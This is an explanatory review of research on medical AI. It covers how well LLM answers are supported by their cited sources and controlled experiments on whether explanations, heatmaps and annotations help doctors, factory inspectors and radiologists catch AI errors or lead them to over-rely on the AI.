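SourceCheckup splits each answer into single statements, downloads every page that the answer cites, and has GPT-4 judge whether at least one page supports each statement. GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs of statements and sources, while the doctors agreed with each other on about 85%.

Even with web search, only 69.4% of GPT-4's statements were supported by its sources, and only 54.3% of its answers were fully supported. More than a fifth of the answers gave no source, which accounts for nearly half of those without full support. About 80% of answers were fully supported when the question came from the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, but only about 30% were when it came from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their problems. The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing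 How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covered seven models and 800 questions. GPT-4o with web search did no better, with about 30% of its statements unsupported and nearly half of its answers not fully supported.

Those models are now old. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them much newer, on 222 questions. They also used a stricter standard, requiring the quote on the screen to prove the whole claim by itself. The last column also counts claims whose missing proof a language model could find elsewhere in the sections supplied.

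| Model | Claims with a word-for-word quote | Claims fully supported by the quote | Claims fully supported by the quote or the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

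In most failures, the quote lacked a detail that was in the claim. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week of pregnancy to lower her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote included the dose and purpose but not the starting week. Quotes that contradicted the claim were extremely rare.

Long sentences made this worse because they contain more details that need support. The quotes fully supported 59.3% of Claude Opus 5's claims under 25 words, and 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. But GPT-5.4 did better at every length, so length explains only part of the gap. Most of the models improved somewhat when told to support every point of each claim.

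The last column is closest to what SourceCheckup measured, because Wu and colleagues accepted support from anywhere on a cited page. The better models now support roughly 85% to 93% of their claims by that looser standard. Their task was easier than SourceCheckup's, though, because every question came from the guidelines the system searched.

An AI's answer can match the guideline it cites and still be wrong, because the guideline may be out of date or misreport its own sources. Jin and colleagues ran their software on about 57,000 cited statements from clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025, and it flagged about 5% as contradicting the cited paper. Two reviewers read 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed 32 as errors, 17 of which were about whether a treatment works.

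### Whether doctors open the sources

There is little direct evidence on how often clinicians read the sources that an AI cites, or on whether they diagnose better when they do. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, some American and Dutch doctors said they checked an answer by looking at its references and considering how reliable they were. One Dutch doctor relied on a gut feeling about whether the answer looked right. These are self-reports, and doctors may overstate how carefully they check. Judging a source by its reputation would also miss the more common fault in systems that search, which is citing a reputable source that doesn't support the sentence.

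*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) reports a randomised evaluation of UroBot, a urology chatbot that gives in-text references with source previews. Its title indicates that the aim was to raise clinicians' trust, which can rise without any gain in accuracy. A direct test of accuracy would give doctors identical answers with and without quotes, include some wrong answers, and record what the doctors opened and what they decided.

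### Step-by-step reasoning for 101 radiologists

The evidence on written reasons is better. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patient cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz and had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

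The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group worked without AI. Each of the other three saw GPT-4's output, including its errors, in a different form: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications (a differential diagnosis), or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Output | Radiologists | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI (95% interval) |
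|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the first answer, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the group with step-by-step reasoning clearly beat the radiologists who had no AI. It also beat the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the list group by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). GPT-4 alone did better than any of the groups.

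Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to believe the model. To examine this, they counted how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's. When GPT-4 gave a list, they used its first answer.

| GPT-4's output | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
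| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such case |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the list followed a wrong first answer 63% to 80% of the time, more than twice as often as the other groups. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. This can't fully explain the result, because in three of the seven cases where the first answer was wrong, the right one was second on the list.

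But the figures don't show that reasoning helped anyone catch errors they would have missed with a single diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 25.0% or 30.6% of the time with the single diagnosis. They also agreed with GPT-4 94.0% of the time when it reached the right diagnosis by a wrong argument. This did the patients no harm, but it suggests the radiologists weren't using the argument to test the answer.

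### How much of the gain came from the explanation

Unlike in the Siemens experiment, the groups in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment received different advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. The extra correct case would raise the accuracy of a radiologist who always followed the advice by five percentage points. These radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so the extra case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points, or less if some of them would have got it right anyway.

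Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. One was a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. In that model, the reasoning group's odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times those of the single-diagnosis group, which is the best evidence that the explanation itself helped.

Another analysis included only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists scored 77.6% on these cases without AI, 89.6% with the single diagnosis, 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list. The reasoning no longer had a significant benefit.

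However, that second check is weak evidence against reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues point out that it excludes the cases where the AI's help mattered most. The percentages are also consistent with a subset of only eight cases. GPT-4 was probably right on all eight, because the list group, which usually followed wrong first answers, still scored 95.8%. If so, the check included no wrong advice and couldn't show whether reasoning helps doctors reject errors.

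Other adjustments also shrank the advantage. After adjusting for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, Spitzer and colleagues put the gain from reasoning over the single diagnosis at 7.0 points, which was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.081). When they adjusted instead for decision time and text length, the gain from reasoning was 4.6 points over no AI and about 2.5 over the single diagnosis. The second adjustment may go too far, because explanations could work partly by making doctors read and think for longer.

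The single-diagnosis output averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief rationale, which may have narrowed the gap. The experiment is fairly good evidence that prompting for step-by-step reasoning produced more useful output than prompting for a ranked list. It is weaker evidence that reading the reasons made radiologists more accurate than seeing the same diagnosis alone would have.

### Trees, tables and highlighted text in a diagnostic chatbot

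In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the layout of explanations in a conversational diagnostic system. Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients with lung lesions, choosing from three possible answers. They saw the AI's explanation as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The researchers also varied how often the AI's suggestion was wrong.

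Layout had no significant effect on accuracy, which ranged from 95.5% with flowcharts to 97.3% with decision trees. Accuracy was significantly higher with the more reliable version of the AI, but only by two points (97.5% versus 95.5%). Scores this high left little room for a better explanation to help. Layout did affect speed, and flowcharts were slowest at both levels of reliability. Decision trees were fastest with the more reliable AI, at 79 seconds a case, but took 107 seconds with the less reliable one, perhaps because doctors spent longer checking.

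Layout also affected trust. On a five-point scale, the doctors rated their trust at 4.17 with highlighted text and 3.02 with tables, although they were almost equally accurate with both. More of them preferred highlighted text than any other layout, and some said it was familiar and kept the full clinical context.

Every doctor in the study saw an explanation for every case, so the results can't show whether any of the layouts is better than AI without explanations. Chu and colleagues also told participants to examine the explanations, which were on a separate page behind a button. In a clinic, a doctor in a hurry could skip them.

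## The case that marked evidence lets experts check the AI

Supporters of marked evidence argue that experts can check it against what they know, which they can't do with a score alone. If an AI gives a circuit board a quality score of 40 and marks a socket, an expert can look at the socket and see whether anything is missing.

Senoner and colleagues built their two experiments on this argument. They accept that a heatmap does not improve the AI's performance, because the score is the same with or without it. But if the heatmap lets experts check the prediction, those who see it should follow the AI more often when it is right and overrule it more often when it is wrong. Spitzer and colleagues make a similar case for written explanations.

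The prediction that users will overrule more of the AI's wrong advice is harder to meet. Users can follow more of its right advice simply by agreeing with it more often, but to overrule more of its wrong advice as well, they have to tell right advice from wrong.

Defects that the AI misses are a particular problem for this view. The heatmap may show no colour on such a board, so the expert has to search all of it. The heatmap could still help indirectly, by saving time on other boards that the expert can use for this search.

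### Circuit boards at Siemens

Senoner and colleagues ran the factory experiment in Zug in the summer of 2021. They recruited all 56 people available on one shift, then excluded six who ran out of time and two who had approved every board. The remaining 48 had worked for an average of 13.8 years and knew the products well. Each judged 200 boards, 28 of them defective, for a total of 9,600 assessments. Both groups had 35 minutes and a reference picture of a faultless board, as they would at work. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was.

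| | Workers with plain AI | Workers with heatmaps | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Sound boards approved | 95.2% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Average time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | – |

(The shares of sound boards approved follow from the two rows above them.)

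Both predictions came true. Balanced accuracy was 7.7 points higher with heatmaps, and the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 12 points. Workers with heatmaps were no slower. They also did slightly better on average than the AI alone, and 73.1% of them beat it. Workers who saw only the AI's score were seven points less accurate than the AI, so on this measure the factory would have done better to let the AI decide alone.

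Senoner and colleagues also describe the result as a five-fold fall in the median error rate, which is accurate for the typical worker. The average error fell less, from 11.4% to 3.7% when measured by balanced accuracy, or about three-fold.

Most of the improvement came from workers accepting the AI's correct decisions more often. The AI's scores imply that it made five errors on the 200 boards, missing two defective boards and wrongly flagging three sound ones. Workers with plain AI overruled 4.3 of these errors on average and workers with heatmaps overruled 4.8, so the heatmaps helped each worker correct only about half an error more. On the other 195 boards, workers with plain AI wrongly overruled the AI about 13 times and workers with heatmaps about three times. In the accuracy formula from the opening section, following correct advice accounts for about 5.0 of the 5.2 points gained in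 ordinary accuracy.

This doesn't count against the checking view, since a worker who sees colour over a real defect and rejects the board has checked the AI and found it right. But it makes the 96.9% figure less reliable than it looks. Many people judged the AI's errors, but there were only five of them. If those five had been ambiguous solder joints instead of, say, dust or odd lighting, the workers might have overruled far fewer.

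The heatmaps also did not make every real defect obvious. Workers who had them still missed 7% of the defective boards, or about two of the 28 each, compared with about five each for workers with plain AI. Because workers with heatmaps overruled nearly all of the AI's mistakes, most of the defects they missed must have been on boards that the AI had correctly flagged, which they approved despite the low score and heatmap on the screen.

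### How far to trust the factory result

Senoner and colleagues used one-sided tests for most of their comparisons. A one-sided test looks for a difference only in the direction the researchers expected, which halves the P value, the usual measure of how easily chance could produce a result. This matters little for the factory results. The P value for overruling wrong advice was 0.007 and would double to 0.014 in a two-sided test, still below the conventional limit of 0.05. The main result on balanced accuracy comes from a regression whose P value of 0.001 is already two-sided.

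The single shift is a bigger limit. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large among 48 people, but all of them worked in one factory, on four types of board, with one AI. The defects included missing, wrong and faulty components, and some of these are easy to recognise once someone points to the right place. A factory that inspects castings for faint cracks, or fabric for small variations in colour, would need its own trial. Defects were also more common than these workers normally see, at 14% of boards. Both groups saw the same boards, so the higher rate can't explain the difference between them, but people who rarely see a defect might treat a coloured patch differently.

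### Chest X-rays and the fall in overruling

The 113 radiologists in the other experiment had an average of 13.5 years of experience. They took part online in early 2024 and could enlarge each film by moving the mouse over it.

| | Radiologists with plain AI | Radiologists with heatmaps | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Films with a lesion caught | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
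| Healthy films passed | 67.8% | 77.2% | 93.0% |
| Right predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Average time per film | 10.71 s | 10.29 s | – |

The gain in balanced accuracy was 4.7 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 8. Again, the group with heatmaps scored slightly higher than the AI alone, while the group given the AI's output without heatmaps scored lower than the AI alone.

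The radiologists were far more cautious than the AI and caught many more lesions, which Senoner and colleagues attribute to the serious consequences of missing one. They also raised more false alarms. Out of 43 healthy films, a radiologist with plain AI wrongly reported a lesion on about 14, compared with ten for a radiologist with a heatmap and three for the AI alone. With about four fewer false alarms, some patients would avoid an unnecessary CT scan. Both groups still had much lower ordinary accuracy than the AI alone, at about 71% with plain AI and 79% with a heatmap, against 90%.

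Radiologists with heatmaps overruled less wrong advice than those without, contrary to the checking view's prediction. The difference was about a third of a film per radiologist. Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for it, and their one-sided tests couldn't have detected harm anyway. So the experiment doesn't establish that heatmaps make radiologists worse at catching errors, but it doesn't support the claim that heatmaps help, either. Senoner and colleagues attribute the gains to experts with heatmaps following more right predictions and overruling more wrong ones, but that explanation fits only the factory results.

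One likely reason for the difference is that dust on a circuit board is easier to dismiss by eye than a faint shadow on an X-ray. But the experiments also differed in the kind of heatmap, the AI's accuracy and the setting, so they don't establish the cause.

### How accurate the AI must be for the heatmap to pay

The radiologists' results can be put into the accuracy formula. Heatmaps raised the share of right advice they followed by 9.7 points and lowered the share of wrong advice they overruled by 6.9 points. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the change in ordinary accuracy is

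ΔA = 9.7p − 6.9(1 − p)

This equals zero when p = 6.9 / (9.7 + 6.9), or about 0.42. The heatmap therefore improves accuracy if the AI is right in more than about 42% of cases. At the AI's 90% accuracy in the experiment, the heatmap adds eight points. At 70% it would add nearly five, and at 50% little more than one.

A threshold of 42% is easy to meet. On a yes-or-no question, an AI that is right less than half the time would be more accurate with its answers reversed, so a hospital would have no reason to buy one. No threshold applies to the factory workers, since heatmaps improved their response to both kinds of advice.

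This threshold may be unreliable, because it depends on the 6.9-point fall in overruling, which was measured on only five films. If the true fall were 20 points, the AI would have to be right in more than 67% of cases for the heatmap to help, and if it were 30 points, in more than 76%. Even then, the heatmap would have helped in this experiment, but it might not help at a hospital where the same software performs much worse.

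The formula also counts every mistake equally. Suppose following a wrong prediction does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one. At 90% accuracy, the benefit is 0.9 × 9.7 = 8.73 and the harm is 0.1 × 6.9 × k = 0.69k, so the heatmap does more good than harm as long as k is below about 13. A missed cancer could well be more than 13 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. But some of the wrong predictions that radiologists accepted were false alarms, and both groups caught the same share of lesions, so the calculation doesn't imply that the heatmaps caused more missed cancers.

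### Dermatologists and melanoma

Dermatologists gained less in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a study that asked 76 of them to distinguish melanomas from moles in magnified photographs of the skin. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, half of them melanomas, with only the AI's diagnosis. In a later phase, they judged the same images with the diagnosis, a marked region and a short text naming the visual sign the AI had detected there.

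Like the concept-based explanations described earlier, this should be easier to check than a heatmap, because a doctor can disagree about a specific sign. The developers trained the model on signs that dermatologists use and had annotated in earlier images.

Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which is statistically significant but amounts to less than half an extra image diagnosed correctly per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. If the explanations had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur about 8% of the time, so the average is better evidence of a benefit than the number of people who improved. The gain was also significant among the 51 dermatologists who used a webcam for eye tracking. Among the 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device, it was 2.3 points and not significant, perhaps because the group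 was small.

The order of the phases is a more serious problem. The explanations always came last, so practice may account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, although the studies they cite are about radiology. They also acknowledge that the dermatologists may have been more diligent in one phase than the other.

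Eye tracking gives some idea of how the dermatologists used the advice. With plain AI, their gaze paused an average of 14.2 times per case when they agreed with the AI and 19.6 times when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Chanda and colleagues interpret the extra pauses as closer examination of disputed cases, which is what checking should involve. But the dermatologists paused over a third more often on disputed cases in both phases, so the explanations don't seem to have prompted the extra scrutiny. They may have paused more overall in the later phase only because there was more on the screen to look at. On the cases where the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the phases.

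An earlier study from the same team found a gain that wasn't significant. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the screen in that study was too crowded, because it showed every sign the model had detected, including those with low confidence. The later system showed only the sign with the highest confidence.

### Brain scans and the cost of rejecting good advice

In the experiments so far, evidence mostly helped by getting experts to accept correct advice. This would be valuable if doctors otherwise reject correct advice too often. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do, with 125 participants from ten countries. Fifty were radiologists, and the rest were other doctors and medical trainees. They read 50 head CT scans and decided whether each showed bleeding inside the skull.

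Every participant read every scan in three separate sessions, in random order. They had no AI in one session, the AI's prediction alone in another, and the prediction with annotations on the scan in the third. This is a better design than the dermatology study's, because the annotated version didn't always come last. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

Rejecting correct advice harmed diagnosis more than following incorrect advice, and was associated with high uncertainty. Gaube and colleagues report that annotated advice reduced this under-reliance and improved performance and confidence, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

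Part of the difference in damage between under-reliance and over-reliance may arise because the AI gives right advice more often than wrong advice. If the AI is right on 40 of 50 scans, a reader has 40 chances to reject right advice and ten to follow wrong advice. A reader who makes each mistake a fifth of the time will lose eight cases to under-reliance and two to over-reliance. The difference is still useful for a hospital to know about, since the AI it buys should be right far more often than wrong, but it doesn't mean that doctors are more inclined to distrust the AI than to defer to it.

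*The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a physician's summary of that version, gives some of the figures. Correct AI advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28) compared with no AI. A reader who was right 80% of the time unaided would be right about 88% of the time with this help.

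This factor combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, and it covers only the cases where the AI was right, in which any reader who paid attention to the advice should have improved. It doesn't measure how much the annotations add to plain AI or what happens when the AI is wrong. Yesil's comparison with plain AI is of opinions. Participants, particularly novices, rated annotated advice as slightly more useful than the bare prediction. Reading time was 1.8 seconds shorter with correct annotated advice than without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

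Other work supports the finding that doctors fail to use good AI advice. In *Calibrating Reliance*, more than 300 medical professionals made diagnoses from knee scans, heart traces, endoscopy images and other material, first on their own and then with AI advice. The advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and failing to follow good advice was more common and did more harm than trusting bad advice. Showing evidence alongside the advice might solve this problem, but the study examined AI advice in general and did not test that.

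If under-reliance is the main problem, showing evidence can make doctors more accurate without making them better at catching the AI's errors, as it did for the radiologists with chest X-rays. A hospital that only wants fewer mistakes overall might be content with that. But the checking view is also that experts will notice when the AI is wrong, and of the experiments described here, only the one at Siemens provides direct evidence for this.

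### The same idea in American and European law

American law exempts some medical software from regulation partly on the basis that experts can check its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain decision-support software from the medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Among other conditions, the software must enable health professionals to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. A chatbot that quotes the guideline behind its advice might meet this condition. An X-ray tool can't qualify, however good its heatmap is, because the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

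The European Union's AI Act applies the idea to systems it classes as high-risk, which include much medical software. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the systems effectively, which includes being able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

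According to Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, the Act entered into force in August 2024, and as of March 2026 its obligations were due to phase in through 2027. Ankolekar reads it as giving patients legal grounds to ask for an explanation of recommendations made with AI, but points out that it doesn't specify what makes an explanation meaningful. For many diagnostic tools, the right in Article 86 may be narrower than that. It covers uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as emergency triage, whereas most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device.

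Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, offers another route to an explanation, but only for decisions based solely on automated processing. A doctor usually makes the final decision, so most medical AI falls outside this rule. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, because the human oversight that protects patients may also weaken their claim to an explanation.

A heatmap may not satisfy a patient. Ankolekar imagines a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of cancer and colours the part of the scan it focused on. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer. The radiologist can point to the nodule, but can't say what the software detected in it. She can still use the colour to find the nodule and judge it herself, which is enough if the heatmap is only meant to help her check the AI. The patient would need a different kind of explanation to learn why the AI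 reached its conclusion.

None of these provisions requires a developer to show that users with the evidence catch more of the AI's errors than users without it. Yet policymakers depend on human oversight as a safeguard, as *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* notes. Research on whether explanations reduce over-reliance has produced mixed results. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work arguing that oversight is meaningful only if the clinician present has the knowledge to judge the output, the mental space to think about it, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to step in. A mark on a scan can help with the knowledge, but a radiologist with ten seconds per film may still lack the other three.

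## The case that explanations persuade users more than they inform them

Critics of evidence-linked outputs argue that an explanation makes advice look reasoned, so users accept it more readily whether or not it is right. A doctor who sees only a high score for pneumonia has to look for evidence on the film. If the software also colours part of the left lung, the doctor may take that area as evidence and, on a busy shift, look no further. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, use the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that a convincing explanation of wrong advice can create.

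Software produces explanations as readily for wrong answers as for right ones, and Grad-CAM heatmaps leave out the evidence against the answer. Explanations in words may have the same problem. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covers research suggesting that explanations can do more harm than good in some situations.

In the accuracy formula, persuasion would raise c, the user's accuracy when the AI is right, and lower w, the user's accuracy when the AI is wrong. In Senoner and colleagues' experiment, c rose and w fell among radiologists who read chest X-rays with heatmaps, though the fall in w was small and uncertain.

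Doctors also follow wrong advice that comes without an explanation. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians decided whether to give a drug to 60 fictitious patients. The drug worked equally well for all of them, but an AI wrongly labelled half as highly sensitive to it and half as barely sensitive. Although the physicians saw the outcome after every decision, they gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled barely sensitive. In a second experiment, physicians failed to notice that the drug didn't work at all. So if everyone in a study sees explanations and many people follow wrong advice, the explanations aren't necessarily the cause.

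### Models with a deliberate bias

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took an online survey about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each worked through nine vignettes (short case descriptions) that gave the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For every patient, they made separate judgments on pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

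Participants' baseline accuracy was 73% on two vignettes shown without AI. Six other vignettes came with an AI's predictions, and one came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Three of the six AI vignettes used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of these heatmaps on the X-ray of a patient without pneumonia. It highlights features outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

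| Model | Change from baseline without heatmaps | Change from baseline with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered only a statistically insignificant 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (the figures in the table are rounded). Clinicians made three judgments per patient, so a fall of 11.3 points means about one extra mistake for every three patients. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases the patients didn't have.

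Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the team had chosen explanations it considered obvious and had expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. Participants may have missed this because they didn't know how to interpret the heatmaps. Someone who takes the colour as a rough pointer to the chest may not realise that colour on the collarbones means the model has ignored the lungs. The participants were also clinicians who decide on treatment, and the researchers acknowledge that others might have understood the explanations better. Radiologists, for example, spend far more time looking at X-rays.

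The experiment is good evidence that hospital clinicians can't be relied on to spot a broken model from its heatmap, but much weaker evidence that heatmaps persuade them. Clinicians followed the biased advice with or without heatmaps, and those who saw heatmaps lost slightly less accuracy than those who didn't. If the heatmaps had made the advice more convincing, the clinicians who saw them should have lost more.

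### Boxes, prototypes and "simple trust"

Another experiment, conducted in 2022 with 220 American physicians, offers more direct evidence of persuasion. It compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, and 180 of the 220 were still in training. The researchers described the AI, called ChestAId, as about as accurate as experts, but its advice was simulated. Each physician received correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two.

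One group of physicians saw boxes around the regions said to support the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, called a prototype, next to the patient's. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation by hand. Every physician looked at the patient's X-ray first, then saw the advice and could accept, edit or reject it.

| | Boxes | Prototype images |
|---|---|---|
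| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

The researchers combined agreement and speed into a measure they called simple trust. It is the percentage by which a physician's final diagnosis agrees with the AI's advice, or departs from it, divided by the seconds spent considering that advice. In a simplified version, full acceptance after ten seconds scores +10, full acceptance after 25 seconds scores +4, and complete rejection after 20 seconds scores −5. A high score means quick acceptance, while a score near zero means slow consideration.

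Physicians showed more simple trust with boxes than with prototypes. The difference was about the same for right and wrong advice, and statistically significant for both. The persuasion view predicts this, because physicians who were using the boxes to check the advice should have become quicker to accept it mainly when it was right. The physicians didn't rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so the boxes may have changed their behaviour without their noticing.

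However, the researchers also describe simple trust as "reliance without verification", and the measure can't show whether physicians verified the advice. Comparing two whole X-rays takes longer than looking inside a box. A physician who accepts the advice after 15 seconds gets the same score whether they checked the box properly or checked nothing. Eye tracking or a record of which parts of the film people enlarged would help distinguish these cases.

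Even if boxes do persuade, they can still make physicians more accurate overall. Compared with prototypes, they added 7.5 points when the advice was right and took away 2.5 when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the change in accuracy is

ΔA = 7.5p − 2.5(1 − p)

This is zero at p = 0.25, so boxes do better than prototypes if the AI is right in more than a quarter of cases. In the experiment, the AI was right in 75% of cases, and boxes added five points.

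When the AI was wrong, physicians were less accurate with boxes than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant, and each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses. If every answer is treated as independent, the true difference could range from about 11 points worse with boxes to about six points better. With an 11-point loss, boxes would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right in more than about 59% of cases.

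Everyone in the experiment saw an explanation with the advice, so physicians might have done better with boxes than with prototypes because the boxes helped them find the disease, or because the prototypes distracted them. Wrong advice also can't explain all of the low accuracy among physicians who received it, since some of the films were hard. Even when ChestAId correctly pointed out a rib fracture, only 46% of physicians with the prototype and 64% of those with the box gave the correct diagnosis.

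### More detail and lower accuracy

*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) did include AI without explanations. In the study, 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images without help, then ten with each of four versions of an AI, each giving more information than the last. The AI had been 81% accurate in earlier testing.

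| What the AI showed | Clinicians' accuracy | Agreement with the AI (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 73.6% | 3.22 |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | 74.1% | 3.17 |
| The same, with the tumour's location | 66.3% | 3.26 |
| The same, with high- and low-confidence areas of the tumour | 66.8% | 3.08 |

All four versions were better than no AI, but marking the tumour's location reduced accuracy by about seven points compared with showing the diagnosis alone, a statistically significant drop. Ud Din and colleagues' review of 51 imaging studies lists this result among the evidence that explanations can worsen automation bias.

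If the marks had persuaded clinicians, their agreement scores with the AI should have risen. But agreement barely changed when the location was shown, and it was significantly lower with the most detailed version. Trust didn't change significantly. Confusion is a more likely explanation than persuasion, because the most detailed version was also harder to understand and slower to use.

Fatigue could also explain the effect, because the clinicians always saw the versions with locations last, after 30 other images. Each set also had only ten images, so if the AI made one more mistake in a later set, a clinician who followed all its advice would lose ten points, more than the whole effect. The experiment shows that adding marks doesn't always help, but not that the marks misled anyone.

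### Agreement with advice the researchers knew was wrong

In some studies, researchers give clinicians advice with explanations, make much of the advice wrong, and count how many clinicians agree with it. Bergomi and colleagues did this with ten specialists in infectious diseases or emergency medicine at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. Each specialist read ten real cases of COVID-19 and saw a prediction of whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. Every prediction came with three explanations, including a decision tree and a chart of how much each symptom or test result had contributed to the prediction. The first five predictions were right and the last five were wrong.

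On average, the specialists agreed with 86% of the AI's predictions. Ud Din and colleagues describe this as 86% compliance on deliberately misclassified cases, but the figure covers both right and wrong predictions. The ten specialists gave 100 answers, 50 on right predictions and 50 on wrong ones, and about 86 agreed with the AI. At most 50 of those 86 were on right predictions, so at least 36 were on wrong ones. The specialists must therefore have agreed with between 72% and 100% of the wrong predictions.

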